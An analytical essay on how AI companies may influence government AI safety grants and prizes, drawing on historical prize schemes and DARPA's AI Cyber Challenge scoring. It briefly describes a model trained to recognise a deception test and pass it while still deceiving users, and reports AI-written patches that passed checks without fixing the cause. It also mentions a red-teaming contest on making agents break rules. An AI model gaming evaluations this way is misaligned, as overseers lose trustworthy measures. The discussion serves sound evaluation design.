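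The lawmakers complained that NIST had not announced a competition for the grants and that outside safety groups often "hide behind secrecy". They also noted that experts disagreed about how to define and measure AI safety, according to a news report reposted by AIPressRoom. That disagreement makes the choice of recipient more important, because a group that receives the money may also decide what counts as safe. NIST said it would reply "through the appropriate channels". Five days after the letter, it asked the public for advice on standards for testing AI, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted this.

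A donor to RAND has no chatbot to protect and may welcome research that embarrasses a developer. But donors who fear catastrophe may push public money towards extreme risks and away from everyday harms such as discrimination. Several philanthropic and investment funds also back the Alignment Project, and the same rule allowed them and company funders to score applications. Bengio advises the project, and his organisation won a grant. The institute had said it would take conflicts of interest into account, and there is no evidence that he took part in the decision.

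An open competition with outside reviewers would have met the committee's main objection to NIST's plans. The Amazon programme already had such a competition, but Benkler's objection still applied because a competition does not change who sets the research questions.

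## Who set the criteria in three earlier prize schemes

The choice of question matters even more in a prize than in a grant competition, because the organiser sets the criteria for an answer in advance. A company can influence a prize while officials are writing those criteria or while judges are deciding whether an entry has met them.

Suppose a government offers a $5 million prize for software that finds deliberate flaws in AI-written code. Company A's program catches 92 percent of the flaws but raises false alarms on 4 percent of harmless code. Company B's program catches 85 percent and raises false alarms on 1 percent. The prize goes to the program that catches the most flaws without exceeding a limit on false alarms. If the limit is 5 percent, Company A wins. If it is 2 percent, Company B wins, even though its program misses nearly twice as many flaws.

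Officials could defend either limit. Company A could truthfully tell them that a missed flaw might cause a disaster, and Company B could truthfully tell them that programmers soon ignore alarms that are usually wrong. Both could give this advice before the competition opened, and their rivals might never hear of it. A vaguer rule, such as requiring software to be "practical for everyday use", would move the argument to the judging stage. Judging is easier to police, and US law now bars anyone with a financial interest in an entrant from judging a federal prize.

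### The longitude reward of 1714

In 1714 the British Parliament offered a reward for a way to find a ship's longitude, its east-west position, at sea. The reward was £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree, according to *Inventing Prizes* (2015), a survey by the economic historian Zorina Khan. The Act named commissioners to judge proposals, including the Speaker of the House of Commons, the Astronomer Royal and the lords of the Admiralty. Cambridge Digital Library gives their number as 22 in *Papers of the Board of Longitude* and 24 in *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779*. The commissioners had no resources of their own at first, and their first recorded meeting was in 1737.

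A navigator can find longitude by comparing local time with the time at a known place, because the earth turns one degree every four minutes. An error of half a degree therefore corresponds to two minutes, so on a 40-day voyage a clock could gain or lose only three seconds a day. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, spent decades trying to build a clock that accurate. Astronomers were developing a rival method based on measuring the moon's distance from known stars, and the commissioners supported work on both.

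Harrison had to do more than he had expected. The main steps come from Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*:

1. In 1761 the commissioners let Harrison's son take his fourth timekeeper, which looked like a large pocket watch, on a trial voyage to Jamaica. The trial seemed to go well, but they decided that it was not sufficient.
2. In 1764 the watch went to Barbados. The commissioners accepted that it had kept time within the strictest limit in the 1714 Act.
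3. In 1765 they recommended paying £10,000 once Harrison had demonstrated how the watch worked. He would get the other £10,000, less earlier payments, once other makers could produce similar ones. Parliament put these conditions into a new Act that May.
4. In 1766 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal and a commissioner, began a ten-month test at Greenwich, where the watch performed badly.

The Harrisons believed that they had already earned the full reward and that the commissioners had changed the rules. When the commissioners asked John Harrison to reveal his design, he walked out, swearing not to consent "so long as he had a drop of English Blood in his Body", but he gave in that summer.

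The new conditions had a sound public purpose. *Premium Inventions* (Khan, 2011) notes that the 1714 Act asked for a "Practical and Useful" method. A single watch that nobody could copy would have been little use to the navy. But Parliament could have required a reproducible design from the start. Instead it added the requirement after the watch had passed its sea trial, so Harrison suffered for the Act's vague wording. Khan argues that when an organiser refuses to pay someone who has met the conditions, other inventors have less reason to trust the next offer.

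Historians disagree about the commissioners' motives. Khan's 2011 chapter describes them as scornful of an uneducated craftsman and says some were competing for the reward themselves. Dava Sobel's popular book *Longitude* makes Maskelyne, who favoured the lunar method, the chief villain. The Harrisons had suspected him since the Barbados trial, where he was one of the astronomers and William Harrison accused him of being a competitor. Maskelyne and a colleague then took turns making the observations in front of witnesses.

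An unlabelled note in the papers of another commissioner, Viscount Barrington, weakens the case against Maskelyne. It states that no commissioner could win the money, according to Royal Museums Greenwich (2011). Maskelyne became a commissioner the day before the board decided to ask for the 1765 Act, so he would have had nothing to gain under such a rule. It is unclear whether the rule became law, and a second article from Royal Museums Greenwich (2011) says only that the commissioners may have considered it. According to the same article, there is no evidence that Maskelyne sought a reward once he was in office, or that the commissioners plotted against the Harrisons.

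Maskelyne still had a professional stake in the lunar method, since he published the annual tables that sailors needed to use it. He also wrote many of the notes behind the board's official minutes, so the surviving record is partly his account. Harrison's own account is just as partisan. In *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), he complained that Maskelyne had insisted on attending the examination of the watch. The commissioners also did not always have full information about Harrison's work. They gave him money for a better clock after his first one went to Lisbon and back. History Today's *Longitude* reports newly found documents suggesting that the first clock had arrived in Lisbon with a very large error, which nobody reported at the time.

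Harrison also used political influence. His supporters campaigned against the commissioners in newspapers and pamphlets, and Parliament eventually bypassed the commissioners and paid him a generous sum. The public probably lost little, because his watch worked and his grievance was fair. But an inventor with an inferior watch and equally influential supporters could have tried the same thing.

### The Royal Society of Arts

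The Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, was a private body funded by its members' subscriptions. Every year it published a list of the inventions and achievements it wanted, and its committees chose the winners. In 1798 the list had more than 240 items, from ways of preserving cabbages to textile machines.

*Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017) examines the Society's accounts and compares a random sample of 2,466 awards made between 1754 and 1840 with patent records. The Society's members were mostly well-off. A year's subscription cost two guineas, when average earnings were about £14 a year. In 1764, merchants made up 7 percent of the membership, and artisans, manufacturers and tradesmen made up 11 percent. The table shows how the Society divided its money between 1754 and 1782.

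| Committee | Share of money offered | Share of money paid |
|---|---|---|
| Colonies | 37 percent | 10 percent |
| Agriculture | 30 percent | 14 percent |
| Fine and decorative arts, and miscellaneous | 12 percent | 55 percent |
| Chemistry | 11 percent | 5 percent |
| Manufacturing | 7 percent | 7 percent |
| Mechanics | 4 percent | 9 percent |

The list reflected what members cared about. Landowners wanted better farming and more trees, and many of the agricultural prizes went to the nobility. The Society had meant its art prizes to improve the design of British goods, but members preferred painting and sculpture, so the money went to those. The colonial prizes encouraged raw materials that Britain needed. Benjamin Franklin, a corresponding member, complained that these prizes drew colonists away from trades that were profitable for them and into work that profited Britain.

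Applicants could sometimes change the terms. In 1760 the Society offered £10 for marbled paper, then raised the prize to £100 after potential applicants complained that the reward was tiny compared with the paper's commercial value. They may well have been right, but they also stood to gain from a larger prize.

The Society did try to prevent favouritism. Members could win only honorary medals, and anyone with a stake in an application could not help judge it. The chair of each prize committee had to come from a profession outside the committee's subject, so a chemist could not chair the chemistry committee. This rule reduced the risk of bias but left some committees with a chair who knew little about the subject. Critics, including members, still blamed results on personal influence and the self-interest of committees.

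The Society also refused to reward patented inventions. John Morris, a carpenter, turned down 20 guineas for his window shutters because he preferred a patent. Khan argues that inventors with valuable ideas generally made the same choice, leaving the Society with minor ones. Only about 15 percent of the winning entries in her sample were of a patentable kind, and most of the period's famous inventors are not among the winners.

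Khan also reports that prizes were negatively related to the technologies that later became important. She measured importance by the number of patents in each winner's field up to 1890, and found fewer patents in fields where the Society gave gold or silver medals. But her sample contains only winners, so she is comparing medals with cash prizes, not prizes with no prize. The difference also almost disappears when she accounts for whether the winning entry was patentable. The result fits her argument that medals often went to work outside the main path of industry, but it does not show that prizes held technology back.

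Her claim that the Society acknowledged its efforts had been "futile" because of its hostility to patents needs a similar qualification. The word comes from a 1913 history by Henry Trueman Wood, long the Society's secretary. Her earlier survey shows that he used it about prizes for improved spinning wheels, which the Society was still offering decades after machines had taken over spinning. Wood did criticise the ban on patented inventions more generally. By 1851 the Society was lobbying for better patent laws, which is stronger evidence that it had changed its mind about patents.

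### A promise to buy pneumococcal vaccines

In 2009 Britain, Italy, Canada, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation formally committed $1.5 billion to subsidise suitable vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children in poor countries. This was an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that meets a published standard. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explain that a prize normally pays a lump sum for an invention, while a commitment pays for each unit and aims to increase production. As with a prize, a company has to meet criteria before it can collect.

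The World Health Organization wrote the product requirements with outside experts. A vaccine had to cover the types of bacteria responsible for at least 60 percent of serious cases in the target region, and had to include types 1, 5 and 14. Types 1 and 5 caused a lot of disease in poor countries, but the main vaccine already on sale left them out. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer had finished or nearly finished newer vaccines that included all three, and became the first suppliers in 2010. The Serum Institute of India did not join them until 2020.

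The requirements therefore had a good medical reason and also suited two large companies. Neither fact is evidence that the companies wrote the standard, since experts who want a vaccine soon will naturally look at what manufacturers can make. However, the closer a standard is to products that companies have nearly finished, the less new research the programme pays for. Kudymowa and colleagues say that the programme built up the supply of an existing vaccine and did not test whether a commitment can speed up research.

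Donald Light, a health policy scholar, objected that much of the subsidy would become extra profit on vaccines the companies had already developed for rich countries. Kudymowa and colleagues cite an estimate of $4,722 per child saved, which was expensive compared with other vaccine programmes. They also list complaints about shortages, weak competition and the lack of incentive to share technology with manufacturers in developing countries.

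Michael Kremer, an economist who helped develop the idea of advance commitments, reached a more favourable conclusion with two colleagues in 2020. They reported that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Vaccination also spread faster in poor countries than vaccination against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, for which there was no such commitment. The comparison is useful, but the two vaccines differed in other ways, and some of the 700,000 children would have received a vaccine without the commitment. Light and Kremer were partly judging different things, since the programme could have paid companies more than they needed and still got vaccines to children sooner.

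### Do prizes reward favour-seeking?

Khan argues more broadly that any reward run by administrators encourages people to seek the administrators' favour. One of her examples corrects a story that Kremer had used to support government purchases of patents. In 1839 France granted a pension for the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, and made the method public. Louis Daguerre had no French patent for the government to buy. François Arago, an influential politician and scientist, lobbied for the payment and also helped to check the invention for the government. Daguerre told the legislature that he could not patent his method, and then obtained a patent in England through an agent.

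Her 2011 study covered 435 important British inventors, 171 of whom had received an award. An elite education raised an inventor's chance of having one by 20 to 33 percentage points, depending on the other factors she took into account, while a science degree made no measurable difference. At industrial fairs in the United States, wealthier exhibitors were more likely to win medals. In *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, Khan (2014) found that awards at fairs in Massachusetts were largely unpredictable and bore no relation to an invention's commercial success.

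This is good evidence of arbitrary judging but weaker evidence of capture. If wealthy exhibitors had controlled the juries, the awards should have been easier to predict. Most of these awards had no fixed target. The British figures include career honours and two Nobel Prizes, and juries at fairs gave medals for neatness and beauty. A prize with a numerical threshold leaves judges less room for favouritism, but it gives companies more reason to influence the threshold.

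Wealth can also decide a contest with honest judges. Samuel Sidney, a Victorian exhibition official whom Khan quotes, observed that wealth must win "when hundreds of pounds must be expended to win ten". Kudymowa and colleagues estimate that entrants in a large modern prize together spend two to ten times its cash value, although they did not check the underlying figures. A frontier developer could afford to enter for the publicity, whereas a university team might need a grant first.

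The best evidence on the other side comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England's yearly competitions from 1839 to 1939. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries. Kudymowa and colleagues report that one of the study's calculations linked each additional medal to an 8 percent increase in patents. Developing the entries cost about three times what the cash prizes paid, so inventors evidently wanted more than the money.

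Unlike the Royal Society of Arts' prizes, those competitions let inventors win a medal and keep a patent, so those with valuable ideas had no reason to stay away. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. Modern prizes usually allow both too, so Kudymowa and colleagues doubt that Khan's finding about patents applies to them. They trust that the effect in the farming study was positive, but doubt that much can be inferred from Victorian ploughs about the size of the effect for other technologies.

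A more recent study, also described in their review, looked at the Pentagon's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Over the next ten years, researchers who took part worked with 31 percent more co-authors a year than similar researchers who did not. This suggests a prize can bring people into a field, though having more co-authors does not necessarily mean better technology.

Khan concedes that prizes may work for medicines and vaccines whose value to society far exceeds what a company can earn from them. Supporters of safety prizes could reasonably make the same argument for research that protects everyone from dangerous AI.

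### Writing a target for safety research

Kudymowa and colleagues report a common rule of thumb that prizes work best when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is unknown. The longitude prize fitted this rule well, because a ship's estimated position could be checked against land. On the voyage home from Lisbon, Harrison correctly identified a headland that the ship's officers had mistaken for another, which showed that their reckoning was 60 miles off. There is no equivalent check for how an AI model will behave in situations that have not yet arisen.

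If a prize went to the first team to cut a model's rate of deceptive answers from 10 percent to 5 percent on a published test, a team could win by training the model to recognise the test and answer it honestly, while it still deceived users as often as before. Keeping the questions secret would help, but somebody still has to write them and decide what counts as deception, and the people best qualified to do so often have ties to developers. Narrower tasks, such as finding known kinds of software flaw, are much easier to score.

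The organiser also has to decide how far the target should be from existing work. If it is too close, developers could claim a prize for a method they had nearly finished, as the vaccine companies did with products already in their pipelines. A very ambitious target might attract no successful entries. The Royal Society of Arts paid out only about a fifth of the money it offered between 1754 and 1782, though it inflated the total offered by repeating unclaimed offers. To choose a target between these extremes, officials would probably have to ask developers which safety problems they are about to solve.

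None of the three schemes is a documented case of a company writing a target to suit itself. Harrison was a lone inventor arguing with his judges, the Society's members chose their own list, and the World Health Organization wrote the vaccine standard. The history is therefore better evidence about biased or poorly informed organisers than about corporate influence on targets. But private advice on a threshold would leave few records, so its absence from these accounts is only weak evidence that companies seldom give it.

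## The AI Cyber Challenge and the US prize law

Between 2023 and 2025, four AI companies helped run the AI Cyber Challenge, a public prize contest. It offered $29.5 million to teams whose software could find and repair flaws in other software without human help. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the contest with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. DARPA (2023) named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as collaborators when it announced the contest.

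DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set prizes for three stages. Up to seven small businesses could win $1 million each for a written proposal, and up to seven semifinalists could win $2 million each. The top three finalists would receive $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the final in August 2025. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, came second, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, came third.

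The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. The finalists found 54 of them and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, but Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 in *SoK* (2026). Their team includes finalists and contest staff, so they had unusually good data but also some reason to view the contest favourably.

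### What the scoring rewarded

In the final, each team's system worked alone for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gave it four ways to earn points:

- 2 points for an input that makes a program crash, which proves that a flaw exists
- 6 points for a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working
- 1 point for judging correctly whether a bug report is true
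- up to 7 points for correctly linking these findings, with a penalty for a wrong link.

A crash, patch or judgement steadily lost value, down to half at the deadline. DARPA added up the points for each challenge and multiplied them by a figure for accuracy:

Accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. A system that immediately crashed a program, repaired it and linked the two findings earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. The same work submitted at the deadline earned 6. If half of the system's submissions for that challenge were wrong, the multiplier was about 0.94, which reduced the 12 points to 11.25. Slowness therefore lowered a team's score much more than inaccuracy did.

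DARPA said it wanted to reward systems for their value to maintainers of open-source software. This is a good reason to favour patches, since a maintainer who receives only a crash report still has to fix the problem. But the scoring weights also helped decide who won prize money. The scores in the table come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award slides by the contest's manager, Carney.

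| Team | Final score | Prize in the final | Points for finding flaws | Rank on finding flaws alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.76 | $4 million | 79.71 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.35 | $3 million | 52.49 | 5 |
| Theori | 210.68 | $1.5 million | 58.12 | 3 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 | None | 54.81 | 4 |
| Shellphish | 135.89 | None | 47.94 | 6 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.03 | None | 70.37 | 2 |
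| Lacrosse | 9.59 | None | 1.68 | 7 |

If DARPA had paid only for finding flaws, 42-b3yond-6ug would have come second and Trail of Bits would have won nothing in the final. Without the accuracy multiplier, Theori would have had 227 points and Trail of Bits 220, so the multiplier earned Trail of Bits an extra $1.5 million. These comparisons are rough, because the teams would have built their systems differently under other rules. 42-b3yond-6ug also lost many of its patch points because of a software bug. Team Atlanta would have won in either case, largely because its system kept running after those of its closest rivals had stopped.

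### Who wrote the rules

DARPA published a draft of the semifinal scoring in December 2023 and took public comments until mid-January. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) criticized the sample problem for lacking basic testing tools. The draft already contained an accuracy multiplier, so Trail of Bits' later gain from it does not show that the firm asked for it. DARPA said it changed the semifinal rules after reviewing the feedback.

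For the final, DARPA dropped a multiplier that had rewarded systems for handling many kinds of flaw, and it let teams earn points for patching a flaw they hadn't found themselves. It last revised the rules on 6 June 2025, 20 days before the scored round. DARPA could change the rules at its sole discretion, though it could also ask team leaders to vote on disputes that arose during a round.

DARPA's *AIxCC Web Schedule* (2025) lists David Brumley, chief executive of Mayhem Security, as scoring adviser. His company sells software-testing tools, so he had both expertise and a commercial interest in the field. The head of challenge design, Isaac Goldthwaite, came from the security company Kudu Dynamics.

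Of the four AI companies, Google had the clearest role in designing the contest. Google (2024) said its staff had helped the organisers design the challenges and the competition framework, and had tested the contest by building their own system. Google's *Supporting competitors for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* said its security experts could also "help develop the baseline for evaluating participants". DARPA required prizewinners to outperform a baseline of the best publicly available tools. If Google was referring to the same baseline, it had a say in the minimum standard for winning.

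The final also used OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for testing open-source software. It relies on fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs until one makes it fail. Every planted flaw in the scored challenges had to cause a crash that fuzzing could reproduce, so a flaw that let the wrong person log in without crashing the program would not normally have counted.

The organisers made this choice because preparing each program for the semifinal had taken a lot of engineering work, and OSS-Fuzz supplied much of what they needed. Google runs OSS-Fuzz and may benefit from better tools for it, but anyone else can benefit too, because the finalists had to publish their systems.

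Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed group, gave the organisers expert advice. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI influenced the scoring, but the record has large gaps. DARPA's rules and scoring guides leave out who chose the point values, the terms of its agreements with the companies, and the advice it received from them.

### Did free models steer the teams?

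Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 for each of the seven teams. At list prices, these credits were worth $1.05 million in total, less than 4 percent of the prize money. The companies had also donated smaller amounts of credits for the semifinal. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues to compare each company's contribution with what the teams spent on its services in the scored round.

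| Company | Main contribution | Known role in the design | Teams' spending on its services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $350,000 in credits, technical support | None | About $55,000 |
| OpenAI | $350,000 in credits, technical support | None | About $20,000 |
| Google | $350,000 in credits, technical support | Helped design the challenges and framework | Less than $5,000 |
| Microsoft | Semifinal cloud credits, expertise | Advised the organisers | About $277,000 |

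Google helped with the design, but none of its models appear in the slides' lists of each team's three most-used models. OpenAI made 13 of the 21 listed and Anthropic made the other eight. The donors' gifts were equal, so they can't explain why the teams preferred some donors' models to others. Quality, price and familiarity probably mattered more.

The gifts might still have drawn teams away from models that anyone can download and run. Zhang and colleagues found that two teams adapted such models and only one used its model in the final. They wrote that the contest gave teams little incentive to invest in open models, because adapting one was expensive and less predictable than writing instructions for a leading commercial model.

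The rules also made it harder for teams to use their own models. A team had to get its model approved at least a week before a round, run it on Microsoft's cloud, publish its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and give the organisers access to its training data. A team that used a commercial model faced none of these conditions, because DARPA exempted outside commercial products from its open-source rule. DARPA reasonably wanted others to be able to reproduce the winning systems, but anyone who runs one may still have to pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

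No similar contest ran without free credits, so it is impossible to say how much they changed. The leading commercial models were very capable, and the teams might have paid for them anyway. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their $50,000 model budget for the round. Team Atlanta also spent a little on a model from xAI, which was not a donor, so the approved list was apparently not limited to donors' products.

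Teams had less choice about the cloud, since they had to run their systems on Microsoft's Azure. The organisers paid for Azure in the final, and DARPA also allowed each team $100,000 of Azure computing during development. Microsoft was therefore both an adviser and a supplier. DARPA has not said whether it received a discount.

### The federal prize law

The Defense Department has its own prize law, which has no comparable rules about judges. DARPA ran this contest under the general federal prize law instead, Section 3719 of title 15 of the US Code. All of that law's main safeguards therefore applied:

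- **Judges.** The agency appoints the judges and may choose them from private companies. A judge can't work for an entrant, have a personal or financial interest in one, or have a family or financial relationship with an individual entrant.
- **Balance.** Agencies must write guidelines to keep judges "fairly balanced" and their work transparent. The law on advisory committees does not apply to a panel created only to judge a prize.
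- **Private money.** An agency may ask companies to help pay for the prize itself or for designing and running the contest.
- **Donors.** The agency may not give a donor "any special consideration" in return for a donation.
- **Publicity.** The agency must consult widely when it chooses a topic, and must publish the rules, the amount and the basis for selecting winners.

The conflict rule covers the people who pick the winner, but not those who write the scoring formula or build the test. It also applies to interests in the entrants, not in their suppliers. An engineer from a model developer could not judge a contest the developer had entered, but the rule would not clearly exclude the engineer if the developer only sold model access to every entrant.

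DARPA went further in one respect by barring the collaborating companies, and their employees acting as part of their jobs, from competing. It required judges on any panel of government experts to certify that they had no conflicts of interest or to disclose potential ones. In the final, software did much of the scoring and people reviewed the results, which left less room for favouritism. The rules do not name the final's judges.

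The ban on special consideration is also hard to apply to free computing. The companies worked with DARPA under cooperative research agreements, a type of contract that lets a company and a government laboratory share resources. DARPA called the model credits donations, but the ban appears in a passage of the prize law about accepting funds, so a company could argue that it covers only money. Even if the ban covers credits, someone would have to show that DARPA gave the donor something in return. A place on the list of approved models could be a favour, or it could be the only way to let teams use the credits.

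### Government prizes for AI safety

The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded the use of AI to repair ordinary software. An AI safety prize would reward work on AI systems themselves, and no government appears to have opened a large cash prize of that kind in 2025 or 2026.

Other efforts were smaller or less definite. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a hackathon in which American academics would test AI systems for transparency, control and security flaws, but it specified neither prize money nor scoring rules. In spring 2025 the UK AI Security Institute worked with Gray Swan, a private security company, on a contest that paid people to make AI agents break their own rules. Frontier developers helped sponsor the contest, and their models were among the targets. The public record doesn't show how much influence each sponsor had over which violations would count.

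Passing the test did not always mean solving the problem, even in the cyber contest, where results were easier to check than they would be in a safety prize. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, patch the planted flaws, then had people inspect the 53 patches that passed every automatic check. The reviewers rejected 20 of them, some because they stopped the crash without removing its cause and others because they changed what the program did.

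A developer could influence a safety prize in several ways. If it built the test, its engineers would know which behaviours the test covered and left out. If it supplied the only model teams could study, the winning methods might suit that model best, and the public would have paid to improve one company's product. If one of its employees joined the jury, the law would exclude the employee only if the company had entered or the employee had another tie to an entrant. An employee who stayed on the jury could favour methods the company already used, perhaps in the sincere belief that they were better.

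### A benchmark that existing products already pass

Suppose a government offers $10 million for a chatbot that reliably refuses to help with dangerous requests. Officials ask a large developer which of two benchmarks, or standard tests, to use. One has 500 blunt requests, such as a direct question about making a poison. The other has 500 requests disguised as fiction or spread over a long conversation. The government will pay the first team whose chatbot refuses 95 percent of the blunt requests or, if officials choose the second test, 80 percent of the disguised ones.

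| | Blunt requests refused | Disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's existing chatbot | 96 percent | 61 percent |
| University team's new method | 93 percent | 82 percent |
| Winner | Developer | University team |

The developer recommends the blunt test. It can truthfully say that the test is cheap and well known, and that its results are easy to compare with earlier ones. It doesn't mention that its chatbot did badly on disguised requests in private trials. If officials follow the advice, they pay $10 million for a product already on sale, and the team with the more useful method gets nothing. This could happen even if every judge were independent and every answer were scored correctly.

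Raising the target for the blunt test to 99 percent would not solve the problem, because the developer could probably reach it by making the chatbot refuse more often, including when people ask harmless questions about medicines or cleaning products. Officials would then need a limit on wrong refusals too.

A better precaution would be to run existing products on every proposed test before choosing one. In this example, the results would show that the chatbot already passes the blunt test and fails the other. DARPA's requirement that winners outperform publicly available technology has a similar purpose, but a small improvement over an existing product could satisfy it. A safety prize could require a larger margin, and someone with no product in the contest should measure the baseline.

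DARPA's final also had a rule that would reduce any one test builder's influence. To earn points, a patch had to stop every crash that any team had found for the same flaw, as well as the organisers' own examples. A safety prize could likewise test each team's safeguards against attacks written by all the other teams. In the example, the university team would then have an incentive to submit the disguised requests that the developer had left out of its advice.
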